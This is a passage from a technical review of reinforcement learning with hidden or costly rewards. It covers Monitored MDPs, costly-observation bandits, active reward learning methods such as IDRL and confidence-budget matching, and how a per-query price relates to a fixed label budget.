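With a monitor that always worked, Monitored MBIE-EB found the minimax-optimal policy in Bottleneck. Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept visiting the marked cells because it never corrected its initial guesses about them. According to the paper, starting all the guesses at −10 would eventually produce the right policy. In a comparison using these pessimistic guesses, Monitored MBIE-EB still did better, especially with the more complicated monitors.

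When the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, Monitored MBIE-EB took much longer but still found the minimax-optimal policy. Removing parts of the algorithm confirmed that it needed both pessimism and observe episodes. Without pessimism, the agent visited the marked cells endlessly. Without observe episodes, it succeeded when the monitor always worked but failed at 5% visibility.

At 5% visibility, an agent told in advance how the monitor works needed about 30% fewer steps on average. It knows which rewards it can see and how often, so it doesn't waste tries on the marked cells. It also has to learn only where its moves lead in the maze, instead of learning this separately for each state of the monitor.

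Monitored MBIE-EB was also tested on the 48 benchmarks that Parisi and colleagues had used for Directed Exploration-Exploitation. It did significantly better than Directed Exploration-Exploitation on 43 of them and about equally well on the other five. This is good evidence that it explores more efficiently, but not that its pessimism about hidden rewards helps, because the agent can eventually see every reward in all 48 problems. The evidence for pessimism comes from variants of a single maze, in which the hidden rewards were as bad as the algorithm assumed.

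The paper reports tuning the sizes of the bonuses and the logarithm's base by hand for each environment. The final values were nearly the same everywhere, but far from those in the theorem. The value of b started at 0.05 and grew slowly with the number of visits. For a problem with only 100 state-action combinations and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires b to be at least 8, so its guarantee doesn't cover the version tested. The algorithm must also keep a separate count for every combination, so it only works on problems small enough to list them all.

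### Learning about hidden rewards from similar ones

In larger problems, an agent can use rewards it has seen to predict similar ones that it hasn't. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a simulated robot that waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid. Watering a dry or partly dry plant gives a reward of 1, watering a wet plant gives −1, and spilling water on the floor gives −0.2. The task has more than 10²¹ possible states, by the paper's count. The robot trains a neural network to predict rewards from what it sees around it, instead of keeping a table of average rewards.

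In the simplest version, the robot can ask to see its current reward for a penalty of 0.2. It soon learned to water the plants without asking and came close to the best possible return. Robots that counted ⊥ as 0 always asked, and robots that skipped the update after ⊥ asked whenever they watered a plant, so using a neural network didn't fix the faults these methods had with tables. After about six million steps, the successful robot got worse and began asking again. The paper suggests that the robot's networks had become less able to adjust to new data.

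In another version, the robot sees its rewards for free in the left half of the room and never in the right half. A learner that stores rewards in a table can't solve this problem, because it can't find out whether watering plants on the right is harmful. But the robot watered plants about equally well on both sides. The mean squared error of its predictions was 1.004 times as large for hidden rewards as for visible ones, so they were about equally accurate in both halves. The robot succeeded because plants that look alike have the same rewards throughout this room, though it had no way to check this on the right.

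The assumption failed when the hidden half also contained cacti, which give −1 when watered. The robot never saw this penalty and watered cacti about as often as other plants, even though they looked different. The 2025 version of the paper described this mistake, and the 2026 version added the error ratio, which was about 2 × 10⁹ here. The ratio shows that the predictions failed for cacti, but its size means little because the error on visible rewards, the denominator, was almost zero. This made the ratio so unstable that the reported uncertainty was more than 30,000 times the average.

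To make the robot more cautious, the paper trains 500 networks, each from a different random start. The "k-of-N" method repeatedly draws N of them and averages the k lowest predictions. With 1-of-10, the robot plans with the lowest of ten predictions, while 10-of-10 averages all ten. The method is milder than assuming the worst about every hidden reward, because it lowers the predicted reward only where the networks disagree.

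The test room had ordinary plants and cacti in both halves and four plants of unfamiliar types in the hidden half. The robot recognizes a plant's type by three features, each 0 or 1. The table shows how many times per episode it watered some of these types.

| Type of plant | One network | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, visible half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, hidden half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
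| Unfamiliar, features 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar, features 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With one network, the robot watered the 1, 0, 0 type about as often as ordinary plants, probably because its features are the exact opposite of a cactus's 0, 1, 1. The cautious 1-of-10 method cut these waterings from 4.01 to 0.75 per episode. About 85% of that reduction also occurred with 10-of-10, which isn't pessimistic, so most of the benefit came from averaging several networks. Switching from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 reduced watering of this type by a further 39%, but also reduced watering of ordinary plants by about 12%.

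These figures measure caution, and more caution isn't always better. If an unfamiliar plant needs water, a robot that leaves it dry loses reward, just as a minimax-optimal agent does when it avoids a hidden treasure. The test also doesn't show that the method would have prevented the original mistake, because this time the robot could see what happened when it watered cacti in the visible half. If all 500 networks had learned only from ordinary plants, they might all have predicted that cacti need water, and the robot would have had no reason to be cautious.

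## How many reward queries are enough

The 1/ρ bound for monitored problems limits the number of steps an agent needs but doesn't determine how many rewards it should query. The simplest case is a bandit with two arms and n steps. The agent queries N times at a cost of c each, then commits to whichever arm looks better.

After N queries, its estimates are typically wrong by about 1/√N, leaving out constants. If the arms are closer together than that, it may commit to the worse one and lose up to about 1/√N on each later step. Its total loss is therefore about

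cN + n/√N.

More queries raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest when c = n/(2N^(3/2)), which gives

N = (n/2c)^(2/3).

The loss is then about 1.9 · c^(1/3) · n^(2/3). A third of it comes from query costs and the rest from choosing the wrong arm.

With c = 0.5, the formula gives 100 queries and a loss of 150 for 1,000 steps, and 10,000 queries and a loss of 15,000 for a million steps. The agent queries on 10% of the steps in the shorter problem and 1% in the longer one. If the query cost rises eightfold, the number of queries falls to a quarter and the loss doubles. When the query cost is zero, the worst-case loss grows only as √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps and 1,000 for a million.

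### Why close arms cause the difference

Let g be the gap between the two arms' average rewards. An agent that guesses which arm is better loses at most ng. As noted earlier, an agent that finds out which is better needs about 1/g² observations. It loses about 1/g in the process, plus c/g² if it has to pay to see the rewards.

The table shows the smaller of the two losses, guessing or finding out, for a million steps and c = 1.

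| Gap | Loss from guessing | Observations needed | Loss with queries at c = 1 | Loss with free rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When rewards are free to observe, the agent loses little by trying the worse of two close arms. A query, however, costs the same no matter how close the arms are. The gap at which the agent loses the most is therefore larger when queries have a cost, about (c/n)^(1/3) instead of 1/√n, where c is the cost per query and n is the number of pulls. The agent also loses more at that gap. If the arms are even closer, the agent does better to stop querying and guess which arm is better.

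Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023) that no algorithm can improve on a loss of order c^(1/3) · n^(2/3) in the worst case. The exponent of n was already known from partial monitoring, but the exponent of c was new. Their Fixed-N algorithm achieves this rate by running an ordinary bandit algorithm and paying for its first (nK/2c)^(2/3) rewards, where K is a number such that the ordinary algorithm loses at most K√n over n steps when it sees every reward. Setting K to 1 gives the formula above.

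In practice, K can be much larger. Tucker and colleagues use a K of about 41 for two arms, 10,000 steps and a 5% chance of failure. At c = 1, this raises the number of queries from about 290 to 3,450, over a third of all steps.

Fixed-N also makes the same number of queries whether the arms are easy or hard to tell apart. Another of their rules queries only if one more observation would lower an upper limit on the agent's future loss by more than c. This limit shrinks with every observation, even one that couldn't change the agent's choice, so the rule can keep querying at the start, when the one-step value of information is flat and a rule based on it would stop. In tests with two arms, it did better than the mind-changing cost heuristic of Krueger and colleagues when the gap between the arms was large or the horizon was long. The older heuristic stopped querying sooner but was much more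 likely to settle on the wrong arm.

### More arms and unequal query costs

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, let the query cost differ between arms. They first prove that in any bandit, an agent can make all its queries at the start and then stay with a single arm without increasing its expected loss. The proof takes any algorithm and moves its queries to the start. It then picks one of the algorithm's unqueried choices at random and repeats it to the end, which gives the same average reward as the original choices. The proof doesn't need a prior, unlike the earlier argument for a Bayes-optimal agent.

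If the arms are unrelated, the worst-case loss grows as n^(2/3) times the cube root of the sum of the arms' query costs, up to logarithmic factors. If every arm has the same query cost, having eight times as many arms therefore doubles the loss. The loss can be smaller when arms are related, because the agent may be able to judge an expensive arm by querying a similar, cheaper one.

The paper also shows that the loss grows slowly if the gap stays fixed as the horizon n gets longer. Suppose two arms have a gap of 0.1, a query cost of 0.5, and normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1. For large n, any algorithm that does reasonably well on every such problem must lose at least about 220 · log n, compared with 20 · log n if rewards are free to see. The loss grows as n^(2/3) only if the gap shrinks as n increases, to the value that makes the loss largest for each n.

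### Exploring first and asking later

In a problem with several states, the agent must also learn where its actions lead, but it can observe this without querying the reward. In reward-free exploration, the agent therefore covers the states before anyone specifies a reward. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) credits a 2020 paper by Chi Jin and colleagues with the first study of this setting, and adds a second stage in which the agent asks a person about a small part of the experience it has collected.

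Each episode has H steps. The person answers "good" or "bad" and sometimes makes mistakes. Let f(s, a) be the probability that the person answers "good" for action a in state s. The true reward is 1 if f(s, a) is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The agent knows a class of functions that contains f, such as all linear functions of certain features of the state and action.

1. Explore. The agent gives itself an artificial reward for visiting states and actions it has rarely tried. It plans to collect as much of this as it can, updates its counts after each episode and plans again.
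2. Choose the queries. For each step of the episode, the agent goes through the collected state-action pairs and picks the one where the reward model is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty as the largest disagreement at that pair between two functions in the class that nearly agree on all the pairs already picked. It repeats this until the list is long enough.
3. Learn the rewards. The person labels the pairs on the list. The agent fits a function to the answers by least squares and predicts a reward of 1 wherever the fitted value is above 1/2.
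4. Plan. The agent uses the predicted rewards and its estimates of the dynamics to find a policy, without acting in the environment again.

The choice of queries doesn't depend on the answers, so the person can label the whole list at once and take as long as necessary. But the agent can't skip a query that a previous answer has made pointless. In the earlier choice between paths A and B, for example, it would still have to ask about B's second reward after learning that the first was 0.

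This also changes the problem by letting the agent ask about past actions, which Krueger and colleagues rule out, and by not penalizing it for rewards it forgoes while exploring.

### The theorem and its two constants

Kong and Yang prove that with high probability, the final policy's expected return per episode is within ε of the best possible, using at most about

H · dim² / Δ²

queries, leaving out constants and logarithms. The abstract gives the bound without Δ, but the theorem includes it.

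The complexity dimension, dim, measures how much there is to learn about f. It is the larger of two quantities:

- The eluder dimension is based on the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which no value can be predicted, to a chosen accuracy, from the values before it.
- The Kolmogorov dimension is based on how many functions it takes to approximate every function in the class to a chosen accuracy.

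Both definitions adjust for the accuracy by dividing by its logarithm. The first divides the length of the sequence, and the second divides the logarithm of the number of functions. For a linear function of d features, both dimensions are at most proportional to d. So a reward that depends on five features can have a small dimension even if there are millions of states.

The noise margin Δ is a lower limit on how far f is from 1/2 for every state and action. If the person answers every question correctly at least 80% of the time, Δ can be about 0.3 and 1/Δ² is about 11. If they answer some questions correctly only 55% of the time, Δ is 0.05 and 1/Δ² is 400.

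The bound doesn't depend on ε because the agent only needs to know whether each value of f is above or below 1/2. The proof shows that after N queries at one step of the episode, the largest remaining uncertainty is at most about dim/√N. Once N exceeds dim²/Δ², this uncertainty is smaller than the margin Δ, so the agent classifies every collected pair correctly. Its predicted rewards for those pairs are then exactly right, so a smaller ε requires more exploration but no more queries.

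The bound is most useful when rewards share a simple pattern. Suppose there are ten states, two actions and ten steps, with 200 unrelated rewards. Treating each state-action pair as its own feature gives a dimension of about 20 at each step, so the bound is about 44,000 queries at Δ = 0.3. Asking about each reward 50 times and taking the majority answer would need only 10,000 queries and would almost certainly get every reward right, provided the person's mistakes were independent.

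Kong and Yang tested the method in a small simulated problem. It needed about 70 queries to get within 0.02 of the best return, while a learner that didn't choose its queries needed about 200. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 queries and 2,000 steps in the environment, at a margin of 0.05. In this range, greater accuracy still required more queries because the agent hadn't yet learned every reward correctly.

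### What happens without a margin

The method treats noise as mistakes by the person, but in the medical trial the results themselves vary. If "good" means that the patient recovered, a treatment that works 55% of the time and one that works 95% of the time both have f above 1/2. The method would give both a reward of 1, so it would not distinguish between them.

If the reward is the recovery rate itself, the agent has to estimate averages. It needs about 1/ε² queries to tell apart two treatments whose recovery rates differ by ε, so halving ε quadruples the number of queries. Choosing queries differently can't avoid this in general, because problems with several states include bandit problems, which already require this many.

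Kong and Yang extend their method to rewards with several evenly spaced levels, again with a margin around each boundary between levels. If the levels are 0.1 apart, no average can be more than 0.05 from the nearest boundary, so a margin Δ that holds everywhere must be below 0.05, and 1/Δ² is more than 400. Finer levels make the problem more like one with ordinary averages.

They also consider the weaker assumption that f is rarely close to 1/2. The probability that f is within x of 1/2 must be below a constant times x^α, for some α between 0 and 1. The agent then has to use a smaller margin as ε shrinks, and the bound on queries grows as ε^(−4/α). Even in the best case, α = 1, halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. The amount of exploration only quadruples, so for small ε the bound exceeds the number of steps the agent has taken.

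### The price of exploration

Few labels don't mean that the agent learns quickly. For problems small enough to list every state, the theorem allows

H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε

episodes of exploration, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With the same ten states, two actions and ten steps, and ε = 0.1, this is about 22 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. This is an upper limit, and the simulation above needed far fewer steps.

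These episodes may be quick to run in a simulator, and the agent can reuse them for other tasks in the same environment because they don't depend on the rewards. In a medical trial, though, each one would affect patients. Suppose exploration takes M/ε² episodes that each earn 1 less than the best policy, and the n episodes after that each earn up to ε less. The total loss is then up to M/ε² + nε, which is of order n^(2/3) at the best choice of ε. Finishing exploration before using what was learned therefore brings back the slower rate, even if labels add nothing to the loss.

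### Confidence-budget matching

An agent can avoid that loss by using what it knows while it explores. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, study such an agent with a limited number of queries and no charge for using them. By round t, it may have made at most B(t) queries in total. An optimistic algorithm chooses the actions, and the agent queries if its confidence interval for the reward is wider than about

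α/√B(t),

where α depends on the type of problem. In a bandit with A arms, the rule amounts to querying an arm only if the agent has queried it fewer than about B(t)/A times. This reserves an equal share of the budget for each arm.

Querying whenever the budget allows also works well if chance determines the situations the agent faces and the budget is set in advance. It can fail if the situations and the budget are linked. For example, a website might get a new allowance of feedback requests each morning but have different visitors in the evening. If it uses every request at once, it never learns what the evening visitors like. Efroni and colleagues show in a similar example that this approach can lose a quarter of a reward per round forever. Their rule would save requests for the evening by no longer asking about the morning visitors once it knows enough about them.

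In a bandit with A arms and a fixed budget of B queries, they prove that the worst-case loss is at least of order n√(A/B), and that their rule achieves this up to logarithmic factors when B ≤ n. Adding a price c for each query gives cB + n√(A/B), which is the expression from the start of this section with a factor for the number of arms. Choosing B to minimize this sum gives a loss of order (cA)^(1/3) · n^(2/3), as Schur and colleagues found.

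In problems with several steps, the agent first sees where it went in an episode and then chooses which of those rewards to query. Efroni and colleagues prove that one query per episode is enough to keep the same worst-case rate as seeing all H rewards. If most rewards are zero, fewer queries are enough. For example, if only two of 200 combinations of state, action and step have a nonzero reward, the agent needs only one query every 100 episodes, but it must know in advance roughly how many rewards are nonzero.

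Their result also gives a limit for active reinforcement learning with several steps. With B queries available from the start, the part of the loss due to unknown rewards is at most of order n√(SAH³/B), where n now counts episodes. Adding cB and choosing the best B gives

H · (cSA)^(1/3) · n^(2/3).

For large n, learning the dynamics adds only a term of order √n, because the agent sees the next state without having to query it. The exponent of n can't be lower than 2/3 in general, since it is 2/3 even for bandits.

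Confidence-budget matching can still waste queries on uncertain rewards that couldn't change the policy. The method of Kong and Yang has the same weakness. It makes the same number of queries for each step of the episode, so in a long-Y of length ten, about nine-tenths of them would go to the stem, which every policy passes through.

### One agent with a known prior

These bounds describe how the loss grows in the worst case, and an agent that uses them to choose its number of queries can do badly. In the earlier example with fifty patients, treatment A succeeds half the time, B has a uniform prior and c = 0.5. The formula (n/2c)^(2/3) gives about 14 queries. An agent that gave B to the first 14 patients, queried every result and then chose the better treatment would have an expected return of 22.2. The expected return is 25 with no queries and 28.6 for the Bayes-optimal agent, which makes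 between one and three queries.

Part of the error comes from leaving out constants. For yes-or-no results with a success rate near 1/2, an estimate from N results has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. The expected loss is largest when the gap between the treatments' success rates is about three-quarters of that, and the agent then picks the wrong treatment 23% of the time. It loses an average of about 0.085/√N per later patient, so the formula becomes (0.085n/2c)^(2/3), or about three queries for fifty patients.

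The prior also affects the best number of queries. Choosing the wrong treatment is likely only if B's success rate is within about 1/√N of A's, which has a probability of about 1/√N under a uniform prior. The wrong choice then loses about 1/√N per patient, so the average loss per later patient is roughly proportional to 1/N. For an even number of queries, it is exactly 1/(8(N + 1)). The best fixed number of queries therefore grows only as √n.

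With a million patients, the three ways of choosing N give very different results. Losses in the table are relative to an agent that knows B's success rate from the start.

| How N is chosen | Queries | Average loss under the prior | Largest loss for any success rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 446 | 560 | 4,300 |
| Worst case, with constants | 1,930 | 1,270 | 2,900 |
| Worst case, without constants | 10,000 | 6,260 | 10,000 |

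An agent that trusts the uniform prior should make 446 queries if it has to fix the number in advance, but it can do better by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. If it has good reason to think the treatments are almost equally effective, the uniform prior is wrong, and the larger number protects it against the closest cases at an extra query cost of about 740.

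## Querying to tell good policies apart

Confidence-budget matching and Kong and Yang's method both choose queries by how uncertain a reward is. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that chooses them by how well the answers would distinguish between the policies that might still be best. An inaccurate reward estimate does no harm if correcting it would not change which policy ranks first.

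In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has only four moves, and it can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and corn. Collecting more food is always better, so only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn every reward equally well would ask for all four ratings.

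The method, called IDRL, lets the agent ask about any state, including states it is not in. The agent can also ask an expert to rate a stretch of behaviour or compare two stretches.

### From a belief about rewards to a query

IDRL repeats four steps.

1. Draw candidates. The agent draws several reward functions from its belief and finds the best policy for each. This is posterior sampling, but here it only produces a list of policies that might be best.
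2. Pick a pair. Among these candidates, the agent finds the two policies whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
3. Pick a query. It chooses the query whose answer would reveal most about that difference.
4. Update. It adds the answer to its belief.

At the end, the agent uses the policy that is best for its average estimate of the rewards.

Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly for information about which policy is best. They rejected this because the agent would need a probability for every possible policy, and because it hardly matters which of two policies is better if their returns are almost equal.

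The calculation is exact if the belief is a Gaussian process, a model in which the rewards of any set of states have a joint normal distribution. The user specifies how similar any two states are, and this determines how much a reward in one state reveals about the other. Let f^π be the list of discounted visits that policy π is expected to make to each state, and let v = f^π − f^π′. If μ is the list of estimated rewards and Σ their covariance matrix, the difference in return between the two policies has

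mean vᵀμ and variance vᵀΣv.

The entropy of a normal distribution grows with its variance, so step 2 selects the pair with the largest variance. Suppose the agent then asks about state s, and the answer contains noise with variance σₙ². From the formula that Lindner and colleagues give for the updated covariance, the variance of the difference falls by

(vᵀΣ)ₛ² / (Σₛₛ + σₙ²).

The numerator is the squared covariance between the reward of s and the difference in return. Step 3 selects the query with the largest reduction. The reduction doesn't depend on the answer, so the agent can calculate it for every possible query in advance.

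### Two routes with four states in common

Suppose two candidate routes pass through the same four states, after which route A ends in state x and route B in state y. The agent visits each state on its route once, without discounting, and its beliefs about the six rewards are independent. Answers have a noise variance of 0.25. The entries of v are 0 for the shared states, 1 for x and −1 for y, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

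| State | Variance of its reward | Reduction from one query |
|---|---|---|
| Each shared state | 9 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 0.8 |
| y | 0.25 | 0.125 |

An agent that always queries the most uncertain reward starts with the four shared states. It learns a lot about those states but nothing about which route is better until it queries x fifth and y sixth. IDRL queries x and y first, so it reduces the variance of the difference to 0.325 after two queries instead of six.

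A query on a shared state is useful if its reward is evidence about x or y. For example, if x and a shared state had the same kind of floor, their rewards might have a covariance of 2.4. Querying the shared state would then lower the variance by 2.4²/9.25, or about 0.62. If the shared state had the same covariance with y as with x, the two effects would cancel and the query would again be useless.

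Measuring information also avoids one failure of Greedy VOI. In the earlier example, the agent chose between path A, worth 1.6, and path B, which had two unknown rewards, each 0 or 1. Learning one of B's rewards could not change the agent's choice, but it would provide 0.5 of the 1.5 bits needed to know the exact difference in return between the paths. IDRL would therefore query that reward if both paths were among its candidates.

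### Tests with simulated answers

In all the experiments, a program answered the agent's queries using a reward function hidden from the agent. Lindner and colleagues compared IDRL with random queries, queries about the most uncertain reward, and expected improvement, which looks for a reward higher than any seen so far. Where possible, they also included a method that picks the query that would change the current policy most, and one that compares policies that do badly under each other's reward functions.

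The smallest tests used ratings of single states and comparisons between two states, with 30 runs of each. In a ten-by-ten grid with random walls and two objects of each of ten types, IDRL found better policies than the other methods for the same number of queries. It didn't query objects the agent couldn't reach. Another test, Junction, has two paths along which the agent moves back and forth at random. Every state on one path gives a reward of 0.8. The best state on the other gives 0.91, but the average there is only about 0.62, so a method that searches for the highest reward focuses on the wrong path. In these small environments, IDRL's reward estimates usually had a larger average error over all states than those of the other methods, even though its policies were better.

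The advantage was small in a driving simulator, where the agent learned from comparisons between trajectories. It was largest in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot had to move to a goal and stop. The robot could ask for ratings of short clips, but 20 ratings were too few to determine all 39 unknown weights in the reward. The table shows the regret of the final policy after 20 ratings for two robot bodies, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant".

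| How the agent chose its queries | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most uncertain reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 updates of the candidates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Asking about the most uncertain reward was no better than asking at random. Both methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, while IDRL first asked about clips near the start and moved on as the robot learned to travel further.

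The last experiment replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and gave the agent 1,400 comparisons in each of eight standard control tasks. IDRL learned faster on average. It was clearly better on some tasks, about equal on others, and worse than random queries on a few, including HalfCheetah, the only task on which Lindner and colleagues had tuned their settings. These results come from five runs per task and are much weaker support for IDRL than the corridor results.

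### Uncertainty as a filter

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, use uncertainty to decide whether a question is worth asking. Their robot learns to grasp objects while a person rates some of its attempts. A Gaussian process predicts the rating from features of the attempt, such as the forces at the fingertips. After each round of practice, the robot selects a promising attempt from those it has already made, for example by expected improvement. It asks for a rating only if

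σ / σₙ > λ,

where σ is the standard deviation of its prediction, σₙ that of the noise in the person's ratings, and λ a threshold set by the user. If the attempt fails this test, or the person has already rated it, the robot asks nothing more in that round.

In three trials of about 150 grasps each, the robot used 6, 12 and 27 ratings to learn to pick up a box of metal bars. A thumb joint failed during the third trial, and the robot requested more ratings as it learned another grip. In a simulated reaching task, raising the threshold λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings and moderately affected performance, but a much higher threshold kept the robot from learning the task.

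IDRL has no such filter. The filter tests whether the agent can still learn about a reward, but that reward may be irrelevant to its choice of policy. On the two routes above, the ratio σ/σₙ is 6 for each shared state, 2 for x and 1 for y. With λ = 3, the value used for the real robot, only queries about the four shared states would pass, and these don't help the agent choose between the routes.

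Some uncertainty also never goes away. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that infers rewards from an expert's demonstrations and chooses where each demonstration starts. One earlier method chose starting points where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. In a "jail" state that nobody can leave, all actions are equally good, so the expert acts at random and remains unpredictable. The learner can keep requesting demonstrations there forever. IDRL would avoid this problem because policies that differ only in what they do in jail have the same return.

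### What a stopping rule would have to estimate

IDRL has no query cost. Lindner and colleagues suggest stopping after a fixed number of queries or when the results converge, and they score only the final policy. They also assume that acting in the environment uses few resources. In active reinforcement learning, an agent would have to take route A to see the reward of x, even if route B looked better.

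For two policies and normal beliefs, the formula behind the knowledge gradient can supply a stopping rule. Let m be the estimated difference in return per episode, and w the square root of the reduction in variance from a query. The query is then worth

w · f(−|m|/w)

per later episode, with f(z) = z·Φ(z) + φ(z) as before. It repays its cost if this value, multiplied by the number of later episodes, exceeds c plus the reward given up to make the query.

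Suppose routes A and B initially look equally good and c = 0.5. Asking about x is worth 0.36 per later episode, so its total value exceeds c after two episodes. A further query on y lowers the variance by 0.125 whatever the first answer was, but its value depends on that answer. If the routes still look equally good, the query is worth 0.14 per episode and its total value exceeds c after four episodes. If A now looks better by 1, the query is worth about 0.0002 per episode and needs more than 2,000 episodes to exceed c. IDRL would ask about y in both cases if both routes were among its candidates, because the reduction in variance doesn't depend on m. To decide when to stop querying, the agent therefore has to estimate how likely an answer is to change its choice and how much it would gain from the change.

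Evaluating queries one at a time could again make the agent stop too early. A safer test uses the best policy that the agent has already computed for each reward function it drew. For each draw, the agent calculates how much more reward that policy would yield than the policy it would use now. The average of these gains over many draws estimates the value of perfect information per episode. If this average, multiplied by the number of episodes left, is below c, no further query can be worthwhile.

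Five draws, the usual number in the Gaussian-process experiments, are too few to estimate the value of information reliably. When path A is worth 1.6 and the other path is worth 0 to 2, perfect information is worth 0.1 per episode, but there is a 24% chance that path A is better in all five draws. The agent would then estimate the value as zero and stop querying. With fifty draws, this would almost never happen. The estimate also depends on the prior and on finding the best policy for each draw.

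Bajgar and colleagues instead aim for a policy whose regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the learner's belief. Their learner asks for demonstrations that help show where its current policy loses more than a small amount. It could stop when it reaches this target, but ε should then reflect the query cost. With 1,000 episodes left and c = 0.5, an expected regret below 0.0005 per episode is too small to justify a query. This comparison uses expected regret because δ limits only the probability that regret exceeds ε, not the amount by which it does.

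### The cost of training several policies

Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022) object in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that IDRL trains several policies just to choose its queries, which is impractical when training even one takes a lot of computation. They instead train a single agent on rewards predicted by a neural network, and periodically compute the true reward for a few of the states the agent visits. They applied this method to designing molecules and to reducing the drag on an aircraft wing, where the reward calculation is known but slow.

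Lindner and colleagues say the main practical limitation of IDRL is its computing time. In the swimmer's corridor, IDRL took about 40 hours, while the simpler methods took two to three. With 20 ratings, IDRL needed almost two extra hours of computing per rating. This may be acceptable if each rating takes up an expert's time. But in the tests by Eberhard and colleagues, evaluating a molecule took between seconds and minutes. At a minute each, an agent could evaluate more than 2,000 molecules in the extra time IDRL took over the whole run, so choosing them carefully might not be worth it. Updating the candidates only once cut IDRL's running time to 20 hours but tripled the regret.

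Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained to separate policies in one environment may also be less useful in another. The grasping robot of Daniel and colleagues, however, could reuse its model to learn to pick up a wooden pestle, using only the ratings it had received for the box.

### Successors in 2026

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the estimation of uncertain returns beyond small grids, again using expert demonstrations instead of reward queries. In a simulated moon landing, the paper tested one rule that selects queries for their information about the rewards and another that selects states where the current policy risks losing the most. Both did much better than random queries. So learning about rewards in general can still be useful, even if it isn't the most direct way to find a good policy.

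Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, call IDRL the closest approach to their own, which chooses rewards to label in a stored set of experience. They train one policy after each label instead of a set of candidates. They prove an upper limit on the loss of the final policy in which the labels matter only through

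√E[σ(s, a)²],

where σ is the uncertainty of the reward model and the average is over the states and actions of the truly best policy. Since the agent doesn't know that policy, the method treats the states with the highest estimated values as targets and looks for uncertain rewards on the way to them. Zhang and colleagues report nearly the performance of full labelling with few labels.

Their limit gives weight to every state the best policy visits, including those that all its rivals visit too. On the two routes above, an agent that minimized this average would start with the four shared states, just like the agent that asks about the most uncertain reward. The limit is a valid upper bound on the loss, but lowering it doesn't always lower the loss. IDRL avoids this problem by subtracting one policy's visits from the other's, but it must find the rival policies first.

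## A price per query or a fixed budget of labels

Lindner et al. and Zhang et al. give their learners a fixed number of labels, while active reinforcement learning charges for each one. Both approaches treat an expert's time as scarce. An agent charged per query maximizes its return minus c for each query, while an agent with a budget maximizes its return alone, using at most B queries.

On the earlier loss curve for two arms, an agent that queries N times in n steps loses up to about n/√N by choosing the wrong arm. If each query costs c, it should stop when

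c = n/(2N^(3/2)).

The right-hand side is how much one more query would lower the loss. Setting N = B gives the price at which the agent would buy exactly B queries. Economists call this the shadow price of the budget, the most the agent would pay to raise the limit by one. The table shows this price for n = 10,000.

| Queries | Loss from choosing the wrong arm | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 |
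| 184 | 737 | 2 |
| 400 | 500 | 0.625 |

An agent that pays 2 per query therefore behaves like one with a budget of 184. In any problem, if the best plan at some price uses N queries, it is also the best plan for a budget of N, because a plan that earned more with N queries or fewer would have been better at that price too.

If the number of queries depends on the results, a price per query matches a budget only for the average number of queries. In the earlier trial with fifty patients and c = 0.5, the optimal agent makes one, two or three queries, with an average of 1.67. A hospital running a hundred such trials would need about 167 queries. A limit of two in each trial would rule out the third query, even though the average is below two.

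### When the horizon or the fee changes

If the horizon quadruples to 40,000 steps, an agent that pays 2 per query buys 464 queries, about 2.5 times as many as before. An agent with a fixed budget of 184 queries can't buy more, so the shadow price of a query rises from 2 to 8. The first agent spends 560 more on queries than the second but loses about 1,090 less by choosing the wrong arm.

An unspent budget has no value, so an agent with a budget should use any query that helps even slightly. With n = 10,000 and a budget of 1,000, it would use all 1,000 queries and reduce its loss to 316. If each query cost 2, the last 816 would cost 1,632 and reduce the loss by only 421.

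An agent may still leave part of its budget unused if querying means taking a worse action. Suppose the fifty-patient trial allows two free queries and the first patient on treatment B doesn't recover. To use the second query on B, the agent would have to give B to another patient, even though its estimated success rate is now 1/3. If that patient recovered, B's estimate would only rise to match A's, so the agent does better to switch to A.

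Setting a price also requires someone to express the expert's time in units of reward. In the medical trial, an evaluation costs £5,000 and a recovery counts as a reward of 1. If the hospital values a recovery at £2,500, c is 2 and the agent buys 184 queries. If the hospital values it at £20,000, c is 0.25 and the agent buys 737.

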